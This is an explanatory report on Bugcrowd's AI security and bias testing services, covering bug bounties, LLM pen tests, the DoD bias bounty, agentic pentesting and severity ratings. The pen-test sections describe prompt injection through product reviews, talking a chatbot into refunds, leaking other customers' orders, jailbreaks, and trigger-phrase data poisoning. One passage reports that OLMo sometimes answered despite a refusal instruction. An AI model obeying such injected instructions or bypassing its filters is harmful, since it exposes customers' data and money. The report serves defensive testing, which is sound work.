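# Bugcrowd's AI testing services: bias assessments, LLM penetration tests and AI bug bounties

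## What Bugcrowd sells for testing AI, and who does the testing

Bugcrowd is a security company that pays outside researchers, whom it calls "the crowd", to find flaws in its customers' computer systems. Casey Ellis, Chris Raethke and Sergei Belokamen founded it in Sydney in 2012, and it is now based in San Francisco. It is best known for bug bounties, programs that pay researchers for each valid flaw they report, usually more for more serious flaws. Bugcrowd runs these programs for its customers by publishing their rules, recruiting researchers, checking the reports and handling the payments. In April 2024, when it began selling tests for bias in AI, the company said it had nearly 1,000 customers (Bugcrowd, 2024).

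The company also sells penetration tests (pen tests), in which a chosen team attacks a system for a limited time using a set method, then writes a report. It also hosts vulnerability disclosure programs, which give anyone a formal but unpaid way to report a flaw. From 2023 it extended this business to large language model (LLM) applications, which are products, such as chatbots, built on a model that generates text, along with the data and tools the model can reach.

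An attacker might need to break into a database to steal data from conventional software, but an LLM application can reveal the same data in response to a sentence typed into its chat box. This attack, called prompt injection, uses text that makes a model follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of its operator or user. An LLM application can also do harm without an attacker, by treating one group of people worse than another. Bugcrowd calls this data bias and attributes it to the model's training data or design.

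The AI services arrived within about a year:

- April 2023: OpenAI opens its bug bounty on Bugcrowd's platform.
- December 2023: Bugcrowd adds LLM flaws to its Vulnerability Rating Taxonomy (VRT), an open-source list of flaw types, most with a default priority from P1 (most severe) to P5. Version 1.14 later adds categories of bias.
- January 2024: the US Department of Defense's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) funds a public bounty for bias in LLMs.
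- 16 April 2024: Bugcrowd launches AI Bias Assessments.
- 1 May 2024: Bugcrowd (2024) launches AI Penetration Testing.

### One job from start to finish

Suppose a bank wants a private bounty on its customer-service chatbot. It first writes a brief listing the systems researchers may attack and the findings that earn money. Bugcrowd tells researchers to treat anything the brief leaves out as out of scope. Since 1 May 2026, customers can also attach reminders and exclusions to particular VRT flaw types, according to Bugcrowd's *Changelogs* (2026). When setting the scope, the bank has to decide, for example, whether a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse) counts as a flaw if no customer data leaks.

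Bugcrowd's CrowdMatch software then helps choose which researchers to invite. Bugcrowd tells researchers that the invitation gives the start and end dates, the prize pool and the number of invitees, so they can judge their odds before committing time. Everyone who joins accepts a code of conduct and standard disclosure terms, and findings stay confidential unless the bank agrees to publish them. Bugcrowd's *Getting to Know the Crowd* also describes an optional gateway that records who reached which system and lets the bank cut off one tester without stopping the others.

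A researcher discovers that a line of text in an uploaded document makes the chatbot reveal another customer's balance, and files a report with steps to reproduce it. The report enters the system as "New". Bugcrowd advises customers that they can usually ignore reports in this state because one of its own application security engineers triages them first. Triage means checking whether a report is valid, removing duplicates and assigning a severity. Bugcrowd's *Engineered Triage Guide* (2023) places this step between the researcher's submission and the customer's review. If the engineer cannot reproduce the attack or sees no harm in it, the engineer rejects the report. The researcher can appeal, but Bugcrowd complains of thousands of appeals that amount to "check again" and asks for a specific argument about who would be harmed and how.

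A report that passes becomes "Triaged", a term Bugcrowd defines differently for customers and researchers. *Assigning Submission Statuses*, the customer version, defines it as a report that an engineer has confirmed as valid and unique. *Understanding substates*, the researcher version, defines it as a report that may be valid but needs another review. The researcher definition is more useful for planning, since the bank still has to agree and no money is due yet.

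When the bank accepts the report, it changes the status to "Unresolved", which means the report is valid and the flaw needs a fix. Bugcrowd advises customers that offer rewards to pay at this point, before the repair. It encourages program owners to decide within 14 days of triage but doesn't guarantee that they will. The bank then fixes the flaw, marks the report "Resolved" and can ask Bugcrowd's engineers to retest. For an LLM application, one failed retry is weak evidence that the flaw is fixed, because the same prompt can fail once and work the next time.

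Many bug reports earn no payment. The security vendor Sophos has run a public bounty on Bugcrowd since December 2017. In *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* (Mythos is an Anthropic model known for its hacking ability), Sophos reports paying for 1,343 flaws out of 7,091 submissions, or 19%, at an average of about $447 each.

### How Bugcrowd chooses and vets the crowd

Bugcrowd introduced CrowdMatch, a machine-learning system for matching researchers to jobs, in October 2021. Its main input is a researcher's record on the platform, which Bugcrowd says includes points and rewards earned, skills, the number and quality of reports, accuracy, depth of testing and the total impact of the findings. The system also uses information researchers provide about their education, certifications and experience, and predicts related skills from their known ones.

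A tester's record also determines what kind of work they may do. Newcomers start on public programs. Testers with consistent results gain access to private programs, including pen tests, and eventually to restricted ones. Bugcrowd's *Guide to Working with Hackers* (2025) calls this a "trust journey" and says CrowdMatch uses the same signals. Customers can ask for more, such as testers who are in a given country, have a security clearance or have passed a background check.

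Pen testers go through a stricter process. Bugcrowd verifies their identity and location, looks at their certifications and training, takes references and interviews them. It also wants a track record with the type of system they will test, and it puts new pen testers on probation.

Bugcrowd is much less open about how CrowdMatch combines these factors. Its account gives no weights, thresholds or method behind the improvements it advertises. For AI work, I worry more that Bugcrowd doesn't define relevant skill than that it leaves out the formula.

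The inputs come almost entirely from security work, and Bugcrowd's examples of system types for pen testers are mobile apps, connected devices and application programming interfaces (APIs), through which programs exchange data. In its data sheet for these products, *AI Safety & Security Solutions*, Bugcrowd promises pen testers with specialized skills and experience in AI but sets no standard for either. Someone good at finding web flaws may well be good at prompt injection, but a record of finding them is weak evidence that a person can recognize a chatbot giving worse advice to pregnant job applicants. A buyer of a bias assessment therefore has reason to ask who will be invited.

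### Choosing between the four services

Bugcrowd's *AI red teaming for safety & security* presents all of its AI testing services as AI red teaming, meaning attacks that an owner commissions on its own system. Pen tests and bias assessments are private, disclosure programs are always public, and bounties can be either. Disclosure programs don't pay researchers, but the owner still buys a service. Red Hat Marketplace's *Bugcrowd Cybersecurity Solutions*, for example, listed triage, advice on fixes and retesting in the package for companies with fewer than 1,000 employees.

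| | AI Bias Assessment | AI pen test | Bug bounty | Disclosure program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Invited researchers | A team from Bugcrowd's vetted pen testers | Invited researchers, or a much wider pool if public | Anyone |
| What earns money | Bias with a demonstrated impact; more impact, more pay | No pay terms in the AI data sheet | Each valid flaw, usually more for worse ones | Nothing |
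| How long it runs | No standard length in the data sheet | A limited period | Set dates or open-ended | Open-ended |
| What the buyer receives | Bias findings in order of priority | Live view of progress, final report with advice on fixes, retest | Triaged reports as they come in, retest on request | Triaged reports; advice and retests depend on the package |
| Question it suits | Does the application treat some groups unfairly? | Does it have the common security flaws, and can we document that we looked? | What will many attackers with different habits find? | How can an outsider who notices a problem tell us? |

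A penetration test produces a report on the work even if it finds nothing. When a bounty brings in no findings, the application may be sound, or the prize pool may be too small to interest anyone.

### Savant Pathseeker: testing by AI

People test an AI system in all four services, but Bugcrowd also sells an AI system that tests ordinary software. It launched this product, Savant Pathseeker, in early access on 28 July 2026 (Bugcrowd, 2026). About nine months earlier, it had bought Mayhem, a company that automates the search for software flaws (SiliconANGLE, *Bugcrowd acquires AI security startup Mayhem*, 2025). Pathseeker uses AI agents, programs in which a model chooses and carries out its own steps, to test a customer's public web applications and APIs. The agents map the target, look for weaknesses, try to exploit them and return evidence of the attacks that worked. They run on frontier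 AI models supplemented with skills from Bugcrowd's own practitioners.

By late 2026 the product was generally available. Bugcrowd's *Deeper than a scanner. Broader than a pentest* advertises 90 free days for customers with a qualifying program, and the offer ends on 31 January 2027. Each test covers up to five related targets and runs for up to 24 hours. The agents can log in to protected areas, and they rate findings using the VRT and CVSS, an industry-standard severity score. They do not test internal networks, mobile apps or source code. The customer approves the scope and can stop a test with a kill switch.

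Bugcrowd does not advertise Pathseeker as a test for prompt injection or biased output. The bank could use it to test the website and APIs around its chatbot, but a clean result would be little evidence that the chatbot itself is free of these problems.

It is less clear how much Pathseeker can find. At the launch, Braden Russell, Bugcrowd's chief technology officer, said AI "simply can't find" zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker), business logic flaws or broken access controls. On the product page, Bugcrowd describes the ability to find zero-days and complex logic flaws as still developing, which is easier to believe. It also warns that some auditors may not accept an agentic test on its own. SiliconANGLE's *Bugcrowd launches Savant Pathseeker for continuous agentic pentesting* (2026) repeats the company's description and adds no test results.

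### AI in the crowd's own work

A human-led test may still involve AI. In TechCrunch's 2025 article *AI slop and fake reports are exhausting some security bug bounties*, Ellis acknowledged that researchers were using AI in most submissions, but said he had not yet seen a spike in worthless ones.

Bugcrowd's queues spiked in March 2026, growing by more than 334% in three weeks, according to the company, which gave no absolute numbers. It blamed "sloptimism", its word for reports that people generate with AI and submit hopefully, with little or no checking. Some reports came from novices running AI agents, and others from automated pipelines that filed near-identical reports in bulk. Security firms also sent thin reports from many accounts, apparently to train their own AI on the verdicts of Bugcrowd's triage team.

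Bugcrowd now bans accounts for that kind of farming, and it may suspend an account for 30 days after ten invalid reports in a row if the cause is unchecked AI output. On 4 May 2026 it limited researchers on its managed bounties to five open reports at a time, exempting those with a good record. Two weeks later it began requiring a live selfie and a government ID for most of those programs. Bugcrowd left disclosure programs out of the identity rule to give newcomers a way in. A chatbot owner who opens only a disclosure program therefore gets reports from the least filtered group of people.

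Bugcrowd still welcomes AI-assisted reports. *Sloptimism is breaking any system built on human validation*, published by Bugcrowd, argues that nobody can reliably detect AI writing and that some of the best research uses AI well. It says the problem is that a convincing report now takes little effort to write but is as slow as ever to check. That seems right, and the problem is worse for LLM applications, because a real attack may work only some of the time and a fake chat transcript takes seconds to produce. Bugcrowd's solution is to require working proof from researchers and to use AI to rank reports, remove duplicates and route the rest to people. Since 2 February 2026, customers have had an AI Triage Assistant that summarizes findings, suggests fixes and drafts templates for retests.

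The flood of AI-generated reports has also hurt honest researchers. Bugcrowd concedes that some now receive fewer invitations, that some organizations are warier of running bounties, and that its triage team has "unprecedented fatigue". Other companies have changed their programs. Hale (2026) reports in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* that GitHub now has separate public and private bounties. Arntz (2026) reports in *Google pauses open source bug bounty program after rise in AI submissions* that Google paused product vulnerability submissions to its open-source program.

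Bugcrowd's statements about training its own AI are not fully consistent. In 2023 it described triage tools with AI models trained on data from thousands of its programs. Bugcrowd now states on its Pathseeker page that it does not use customer or researcher data to train or tune AI models. The "Zero Training Policy" in Bugcrowd's *New Core AI Platform Capabilities* covers the AI features that customers use, such as the AI Triage Assistant. Under the policy, Bugcrowd promises that customer data will never be used to train third-party models, and that the features use the data only to produce their immediate output and do not retain it. An organization can also switch off the LLM features. Practice may have changed since 2023, or the newer promises may cover only some of Bugcrowd's tools. A customer whose chatbot reports will contain personal data should make sure the contract states whether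 Bugcrowd can use that data to train AI.

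## Running an AI bias assessment

In an AI Bias Assessment, invited researchers compete to make a customer's LLM application treat people unfairly. The customer must first decide what it means by bias. It then sets the duration, scope, severity scoring and rewards with Bugcrowd's guidance, according to the service's data sheet, *AI Bias Assessment*.

### What the buyer decides

Bugcrowd's description of data bias is broad enough to cover a chatbot that uses a slur, repeats a stereotype about women or steers older customers toward worse loans. US discrimination law is narrower and concerns protected classes, which are groups that share a trait such as sex, race, age or pregnancy. A bank might choose the legal definition if it is worried about lawsuits, or the broader one if it is worried about screenshots of embarrassing answers.

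Either way, testers need a stated standard that they can show the chatbot fails to meet. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) defines a flaw as unexpected behavior outside a model's stated intent and scope, and argues that developers should state the intent in measurable terms. One of its examples is an image generator whose developers promise that it will depict professions at US demographic rates. The bank could promise that its chatbot's rates of recommending a loan will differ by no more than five percentage points between customers who differ only in a protected trait. If it promised equal rates with no tolerance, any gap would strictly be a violation.

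The scope should cover the whole application, including its filters and hidden instructions. At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, 495 people hunted for flaws in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and the organizers handled the reports on Bugcrowd's platform. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the organizers discovered partway through that OLMo's safety filter did not block the harmful requests it caught. It only sent OLMo an instruction to refuse, and OLMo sometimes answered anyway. Testing OLMo or the filter model alone would have missed this problem.

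The buyer can use earlier contests as a guide to how long the assessment should run. In *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*, Kucenko, Dennler and He (2025) surveyed the five bias bounty programs they could find. The public contests among them had run for between one week and two months. A bank should keep the same version of the chatbot running throughout, or it may be unable to reproduce the early reports.

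Researchers look for the harms that the severity scale rewards. Twitter ran the first known bias bounty in 2021. It covered the tool that cropped users' photos and gave more points to harms that affected more people. The Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against harmful AI, objected that this discouraged researchers from looking for bias against small groups such as trans people. A buyer can avoid the problem by scoring the harm to each person separately from the number of people affected. Experts consulted for *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of systems for reporting AI flaws, asked for a similar separation between harm to individuals and harm to society.

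Rewards are hard to get right. Twitter split $7,000 among five winners, and about 25 other participants got nothing. The DEF CON organizers instead paid for each accepted report. On the first day, they added a $50 prize for interesting single prompts to the existing $500 prize for systematic flaws. The small prize kept people participating, including a security engineer who had been frustrated by early rejections and went on to earn $2,350. But it also brought in so many one-off jailbreaks that by evening the organizers had stopped paying $50 for them.

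Bugcrowd promises testers who are experts in "bias-specific prompt engineering". Technical skill helps, but it may not be the hardest thing to find. Guo, Venkit and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing AI Bias by Crowdsourcing*, studied a university contest for non-experts and identified reproducible biases in eight categories from the entries. Kucenko and colleagues found that winners of bias bounties mostly had quantitative backgrounds, even where the contest required no coding. The bank should ask for some testers who know lending and some from the groups it is worried about, but it shouldn't make them disclose their own traits. Kucenko and colleagues describe a workshop on bias bounties at which queer participants raised the risk of forced outing.

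The last decision is who has the final word on a finding. As with a bounty, Bugcrowd pays the researcher only after the customer approves the finding. This is more awkward in a bias assessment, because approving a finding may mean admitting to discrimination. Cattell and colleagues argue that a model's owner should not be the sole judge, and propose an independent panel for disputes. A private buyer could instead name one outside reviewer in the brief, which would be cheaper than a panel and probably enough.

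### The bias types in VRT 1.14

Bugcrowd added eight types of bias to the VRT on 9 July 2024, almost three months after it began selling the assessments. It defines them as follows.

| Type | Behavior | Cause given in the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Representation bias | Poor results for some groups | Training data that omits or underrepresents them |
| Pre-existing bias | Poor results for some groups | Historical or social prejudice in the training data or its labels |
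| Processing bias | Biased decisions or predictions | The algorithm's design or its training data |
| Aggregation bias | Systematic favoritism between demographic groups | Skewed training data, or too little data on a group |
| Confirmation bias | Selective use of information that fits existing beliefs | Probably too much synthetic (artificially generated) data |
| Systemic bias | Consistent favoring of certain groups | Design, training data, or historical and structural factors |
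| Context ignorance | Decisions that ignore the wider context | Design or training data |
| Implicit bias | Biased decisions | Biases that usually come from the developers |

All eight have the priority "varies", according to the changelog in Bugcrowd's *Vulnerability Rating Taxonomy*, and no release up to version 1.15.1 in March 2025 changed that. Prompt injection, by contrast, entered the list as P1. A case-by-case priority is sensible for bias, since a stereotype in a poem and a stereotype in a loan decision do very different damage, but it means a buyer can't use the VRT to determine what a finding is worth. Bugcrowd says its engineers use a separate bias severity rating system, and a buyer should ask to see it before signing.

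The bigger difficulty is that every definition includes a cause, and an outside tester sees only outputs. Suppose a chatbot recommends men for promotion more often than equally qualified women. That is favoritism between demographic groups, so it could be aggregation bias or systemic bias. It could also be representation bias if the training data contained few senior women, and it is implicit bias if the developers' own attitudes shaped the data. The transcript looks the same in every case, and the bank may not know the cause either, because it probably rents its model from another company and can't inspect the training data.

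Two researchers can file the same behavior under different types, so whoever removes duplicates has to compare the behavior instead of the label. A wrong label can also lead to the wrong repair, such as new training data when the fault is in a hidden instruction. Bugcrowd's own lists differ slightly. The data sheet includes "general skewing", which is not in VRT 1.14, and describes aggregation bias as wrong assumptions made when combining data.

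It seems better to have testers report the trait, the task and the harm, and to treat the VRT type as a guess about the cause. Reports also need more detail than a standard form may ask for. Longpre and colleagues counted seven fields on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form and 53 on the form from MITRE ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI. Developers told the researchers that they need to know the model's version, how the user reached it and where the user was. For bias, the brief should also ask for every prompt the tester tried, including those that showed no bias.

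### The Defense Department's bias bounty

CDAO, the Defense Department's AI office, funded the best-documented bias test on Bugcrowd's platform in early 2024. It had advertised for a contractor the previous July. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon looking for contractors to set up AI ‘bias bounty’ programs* (2023), the office wanted the contractor to recruit and vet researchers, judge their submissions, suggest fixes and prepare the department to run such programs itself. It chose ConductorAI, a software company that audits AI, which partnered with Bugcrowd.

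The department's announcement, *CDAO Launches First DoD AI Bias Bounty* (2024), listed the contest's dates as 29 January to 27 February. Kucenko and colleagues wrote that it lasted a month and a half, so it may have overrun. The contest was public, unlike the product Bugcrowd launched that April. Anyone in the United States could enter, and the organizers required no coding experience.

Entrants typed prompts into a chat window connected to an open-source model. They had to invent plausible military uses for the model, such as choosing people for officer training. They reported biased answers with a button in the same window. Bugcrowd's engineers triaged the reports and ConductorAI scored them.

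The prize money totaled $24,000. The first 35 people to produce five valid findings qualified for a final round, which paid $9,000 for first place, $5,000 for second and $2,000 for third. Qualifiers received $250. These amounts add up to $24,000 if the top three got only their prizes and the other 32 qualifiers got $250 each. In that case, the top three received two thirds of the money, and everyone else earned at most $50 per valid finding.

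Keith Hoodlet, a security professional then working at GitHub, won. Hoodlet's account, *Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias*, appeared on the blog securingdev. The model discriminated against pregnant women, assumed that senior officers were men and often answered "yes, sir!". When asked which companies' proposals should go forward, it regularly chose companies led by men with Anglo-Saxon names. When asked to pick a diverse group for a medical research project, it picked young men.

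Hoodlet submitted 150 findings and found the judging maddening. Triage rejected several reports because the model had hedged with words such as "might" or "likely", as in a statement that women were likely to be caretakers in the home. Other findings passed the reproduction check, but the client ruled without explanation that they showed no bias. In the worst episode, the organizers had accepted about a dozen findings that Bugcrowd rated P3 and ConductorAI scored as the equivalent of P2. When Hoodlet asked Bugcrowd to correct the priority, their status became "Not Applicable". ConductorAI then changed some of the rules just before the final round to steer researchers toward the findings it wanted.

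Hoodlet also made allowances for the organizers, who had no earlier contest to copy, no list of bias types and no clear test for whether an answer was biased. A debrief with both companies was cordial, and Hoodlet urged them to tell researchers sooner when they had seen enough of one kind of finding. This is only the most successful contestant's account, and people who did the work and won nothing might be less forgiving.

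The brief may have caused some of the trouble. Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* quotes its definition of bias, which begins with the legal idea of a disproportionate impact on a protected class. The next sentence equates bias with "prejudice or unfair inaccuracies". Calling women likely caretakers is prejudice, but it has no measurable impact on anyone if it doesn't affect a decision. A researcher and a judge could therefore both read the brief carefully and disagree about whether it counts as bias.

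CDAO does not appear to have published the results. The Department of Defense's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine* (2025), a release about a later exercise, contains one sentence about a "valuable" exercise with a financial bounty in spring 2024, presumably this one. It doesn't give the number of participants or valid findings. Bugcrowd quotes ConductorAI's founder calling the partnership "highly successful", also without figures.

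CDAO had promised that a second bias bounty would soon follow. Kucenko and colleagues searched for it in November 2024 and found nothing, and CDAO lists no launch among its announcements from the first half of that year. Bugcrowd may never have been meant to run the second bounty. The original announcement named two partners for the two bounties, ConductorAI with Bugcrowd and a separate group called BiasBounty.AI, and assigned scoring for the first bounty to ConductorAI and Bugcrowd.

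CDAO continued crowdsourced testing. The nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran the later exercise, which covered medical uses of chatbots. More than 200 people, including military clinicians, produced over 800 findings of possible flaws and biases. In DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare system’*, a spokesperson confirmed that some of the findings involved demographics but shared little else.

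### What would prove a bias

In the final round, Hoodlet began recording the tests to show that the results were reproducible. In one test, the model chose the same three of five people ten times in a row. Hoodlet wrote that this would happen at random less than 0.06% of the time, but the actual probability is far lower. There are ten ways to choose three people from five, so if the model chose at random, the chance that the next nine picks would all match the first is (1/10)⁹, or one in a billion.

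But ruling out chance does not establish bias. Repeating a prompt shows only that the output is stable, and many chatbots give nearly the same answer every time, whatever the reason for it. The chatbot might have chosen the three people because they were the best qualified, or because they were the first three on the list.

To show bias, the tester has to change the protected trait and nothing else. Hoodlet describes doing something like this, holding most factors constant and varying one or two, but gives no figures from those comparisons. A full test might go like this:

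1. Write 200 different rosters of five candidates for officer training.
2. Make two versions of each roster, identical except that one candidate is a man in one version and a woman in the other.
3. Shuffle the order of candidates from roster to roster, but keep it the same within each pair.
4. Count how often the model selects that candidate in each version.

The tester should change as few words as possible. Swapping "James" for "Keisha" changes the apparent race as well as the sex.

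Suppose, with invented figures, that the model selects the man in 120 of 200 prompts and the woman in 90 of 200. That is 60% against 45%, a gap of 15 percentage points. Treating the two sets of prompts as separate samples, the standard error of the gap is:

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 200 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 200) ≈ 0.049

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 10 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 25 points. This is good evidence of a bias, but not of its exact size. The result would only just count as a violation under the bank's five-point tolerance.

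Comparing the pairs gives a more precise estimate, because the rosters where both versions got the same answer add no noise. If the model chose only the man in 45 pairs and only the woman in 15, the gap is still 15 points, but the interval narrows to about 8 to 22 points. With 20 rosters instead of 200 and the same percentages, the simpler calculation would give an interval from about −16 to 46 points, which is compatible with no bias.

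Running a single roster 200 times would also be insufficient, since it would measure the model's behavior only on that roster. The DEF CON judges set a similar standard. In *How I Won DEF CON’s Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, published by CSET, a Georgetown University research center, the winner of the prize for best single submission recalls that the top tier required hundreds of samples. The winner's first attempt had eight prompts that reliably made OLMo give false legal information, and the judges asked for 20.

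### What the crowd adds, and what it can't measure

Bugcrowd's bias assessments are best compared with in-house testing. A bank's own analysts could run the paired test above in an afternoon, once they knew which trait and task to test. When Bugcrowd launched the assessments, it compared them with security scanners and traditional penetration tests, which it said cannot detect bias. That may be true.

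A crowd is useful for working out where to look for bias. An analyst might well check sex and race but never think of pregnancy. Twitter's organizers said their entrants had found biases well beyond race and gender. Kucenko and colleagues describe a trial in which 83 students, in 36 teams, looked for groups that a model served badly. Teams that combined their own analysis with automated search did better than those that relied on algorithms alone.

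A crowd's reports can't show how common a bias is, however, because researchers who want a prize try prompts until one works, then report that one. Three hundred reports about age and ten about disability might mean that age bias is worse, that it is easier to find, or that the first person to win money had reported it. The 800 findings from the medical exercise are likewise a count of what people noticed, and nobody can turn them into a rate without knowing how many ordinary conversations would have gone wrong.

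This kind of selection can mislead even a careful tester. Suppose a model has no bias, and a researcher runs separate paired tests on 20 traits at the usual 5% significance level. The chance that at least one test will appear to show bias is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the researcher submits only that test, the report will look rigorous. Bugcrowd's engineers can guard against this by rerunning the comparison on prompts the researcher has never seen.

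It also helps to log everything. At DEF CON, the software recorded every prompt and answer, so nobody could hide failed attempts. McGregor and colleagues still rejected most submissions at the first stage, usually because the submissions showed one example of a known weakness and no pattern. Cattell and colleagues explain that this is fair because everyone expects a model to make some mistakes. The question is whether an unbiased sample of its answers would break its makers' promise.

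To measure how often its customers encounter a bias, the bank would have to draw prompts at random from real conversations, remove personal details, and run the paired test on them. A bounty log can't serve as that sample because the people writing the prompts are trying to cause failures. The bank could use the crowd's findings to choose which traits to vary in the test.

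## Running a penetration test on an LLM application

In an AI pen test, the team works through a checklist of known LLM flaws. Bugcrowd says a test can start in as little as 72 hours. Every customer gets vetted testers, round-the-clock access to findings and progress, a detailed final report, and retesting with one update to the report.

Whether a retest is included may depend on the contract. Bugcrowd's *Penetration testing for AI* lists four pen test tiers (Basic, Standard, Plus and Max) and mentions retesting only for Plus and Max. It lists no tier as covering LLM applications, so a buyer should have the retest written into the contract.

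### Access, scope and testers

Suppose an online shop wants to test its support chatbot. The first job is to list everything the chatbot can read and do, because that determines how much damage an attacker can cause through it. Bugcrowd's *The Promptfather*, a guide for researchers, puts this mapping before any attack and tells testers to track the actions that change data. The shop can save the team time by handing over a list like this one:

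| What the chatbot can reach | Who controls it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Help pages | Staff | A tampered page misleads customers |
| Product reviews | Anyone with an account | A review carries hidden instructions into other customers' chats |
| Order records | The shop's database | One customer reads another's name and address |
| Refund tool | The chatbot, within any limits set in code | An attacker talks the chatbot into paying out |

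The shop should also note whose permissions each tool uses. If the order lookup runs under a single account that can read every order, only the model's instructions stop one customer from seeing another's orders. If it uses the customer's own login, the database can refuse requests for other customers' orders, whatever query the model sends. GCVE's *CWE 1427*, a copy of the standard catalog entry for prompt injection, traces the weakness to designs that feed a model trusted and untrusted instructions without distinguishing them. Reviews are one source of untrusted instructions.

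The scope should include the website and APIs around the chatbot. Joseph Thacker, a security researcher quoted in Bugcrowd's launch post, finds that many new AI applications also have traditional flaws, especially those from startups and small teams. *Testing AI-powered systems at scale via Bug Bounty, part 1*, from the rival platform YesWeHack, gives the example of a chatbot that exposes users' conversation histories through an insecure direct object reference (IDOR). An application with this flaw returns a record to anyone who supplies its identifier, without checking whose record it is. Testers who only typed into the chat box could easily miss it.

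Testing is safest on a copy of the chatbot that has invented customers and a refund tool that moves no money. Testers need at least two customer accounts so that they can show how to use one to reach the other's data, without touching a real person's order.

Bugcrowd then picks the team with CrowdMatch. The company does not say on its product page what pen testers earn for completing the checklist. The Max tier adds a bug bounty to the checklist, and Bugcrowd advertises the option of "incentivizing pentesters for results". A buyer should ask how pay is split between fixed fees and bounties, because a fixed fee does not reward thoroughness and bounties give testers little reason to spend a day on the dull checklist items.

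### What is on the checklist

Bugcrowd bases its method on its Vulnerability Rating Taxonomy (VRT), which draws on the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications and on flaws that researchers have reported on the platform. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks. Ads Dawson, a core member of its LLM project, contributed to VRT 1.12, which Bugcrowd released on 18 December 2023 with four LLM flaw types.

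| Flaw type | What goes wrong | Default in VRT 1.12 | Nearest entries in VRT 1.17 | OWASP 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | An attacker's text makes the model behave maliciously | P1 | System prompt leakage, P2 | LLM01, LLM07 |
| Output handling | Other software accepts the model's output without checking it | P1 | Cross-site scripting, P3; Markdown or HTML injection, P4 | LLM05 |
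| Training data poisoning | An attacker's input corrupts what the model learns | P1 | Backdoor injection or bias manipulation, P1 | LLM04 |
| Excessive agency | The model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than intended | P2 | None | LLM06 |

Output handling is the least familiar of the four. If a chatbot's answer contains web code and the shop's site displays it unfiltered, the code may run in the reader's browser, which is called cross-site scripting. The damage can be worse when an application runs code that a model has written. NVIDIA describes an AI analytics system in which this let an attacker execute code remotely. It recommends running all such code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the harm.

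Bugcrowd has since reorganized the AI part of the VRT. Version 1.17, announced on 21 August 2025, divides AI flaws more finely and often by their effect, according to the copy in docs.rs' *bugcrowd-vrt 1.17.0*. Leaking one customer's personal data to another is rated P1, as is leaking an access key. An attack that takes down the whole application is P2, but one that affects only a single customer organization is P4. Bugcrowd's *VRT Update (1.19.1)*, which announces a later release, lists no AI changes, so these ratings are probably still current.

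Excessive agency no longer has its own entry in Bugcrowd's Vulnerability Rating Taxonomy (VRT), although OWASP's 2025 list includes it and Bugcrowd still advertises it as a target of the test. The shop should make sure the checklist covers it, because a refund tool with no spending limit is a serious problem even if no VRT entry matches it.

Prompt injection is still first on OWASP's 2025 list. In SE Radio's *Sourabh Satish on Prompt Injection* (2025), Satish, the co-founder of the security company Pangea, explains why. Besides the entries in the table, the list covers sensitive information disclosure, supply chain flaws (in the outside models, data and software that go into the product), misinformation, unbounded consumption (running up costs or exhausting capacity), and weaknesses in the numerical indexes that applications use to search documents. VRT 1.17 has AI entries related to all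 of these except supply chain flaws, though Bugcrowd's *Ultimate Guide to AI Safety and Security* (2024) treats those as a type of attack on AI.

### Why the test says little about poisoned training data

Bugcrowd advertises that its AI pen tests check for the risk of training data poisoning. This is the weakest item on the checklist, because testers of a finished application normally see only its answers. Someone who poisoned the data could have made the model misbehave only when a particular phrase appears. The model will look normal unless the testers happen to type that phrase. If they find a strange answer, they can't easily tell whether an attacker planted it or the model learned something wrong.

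Testers can report more if the shop gives them access to the training pipeline. They could check whether customers' chats are used in later training, who can add or relabel examples, and whether anyone reviews the changes. A shop that rents its model can't provide most of this access, and its supplier may not either.

Testers can try a related attack from outside, which Bugcrowd also describes: poisoning the documents that an application looks up while answering. A tester could add a harmless false statement to a review, then check from a second account whether the chatbot repeats it. If it does, the shop's document store has a weakness, but the test doesn't examine the model's training data. If the testers had no pipeline access, the final report should mark training data poisoning as "not tested", because a green tick would mislead the reader.

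### Rating what the testers find

When Bugcrowd introduced the 2023 ratings, it gave jailbreaks as an example of prompt injection. Getting a chatbot to swear in a private chat was therefore a P1 by default, the same priority as using it to steal customer records. A separate Bugcrowd guide also lists jailbreaks under direct prompt injection. OpenAI excluded jailbreaks from the bounty it opened on Bugcrowd in 2023.

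Microsoft rates prompt injections by their consequences. Microsoft (2023) already gave higher severity to flaws that affect other users. Microsoft's current scale for AI systems rates a prompt injection "Critical" if the attacker can take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the victim doing anything. If the victim has to click something, the rating drops to "Important". The scale lists no severity for an injection that only influences the model's output. Microsoft assesses harmful content separately, as in or out of scope, without a severity rating.

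Two hypothetical findings from the shop's test show the difference. In the first, a customer types an instruction that makes the chatbot insult the shop, and only that customer sees the result. In the second, a customer's instruction makes the chatbot look up a stranger's order and reveal the stranger's name, address and purchases.

| Scale | Changes only the attacker's own chat | Exposes another customer's order |
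|---|---|---|
| VRT 1.12 | P1 | P1 |
| VRT 1.17 | No clear entry | P1, as a leak of personal data between customers |
| Microsoft | No severity shown | Critical |
| Sensible rating for the shop | P5, or a content complaint | P1 |

Rating the first finding P5 would match how the VRT treats ordinary software. In version 1.17, cross-site scripting that people can only inflict on themselves is P5. The rating should rise if the same trick works through a product review, because the attacker could then change what other customers see.

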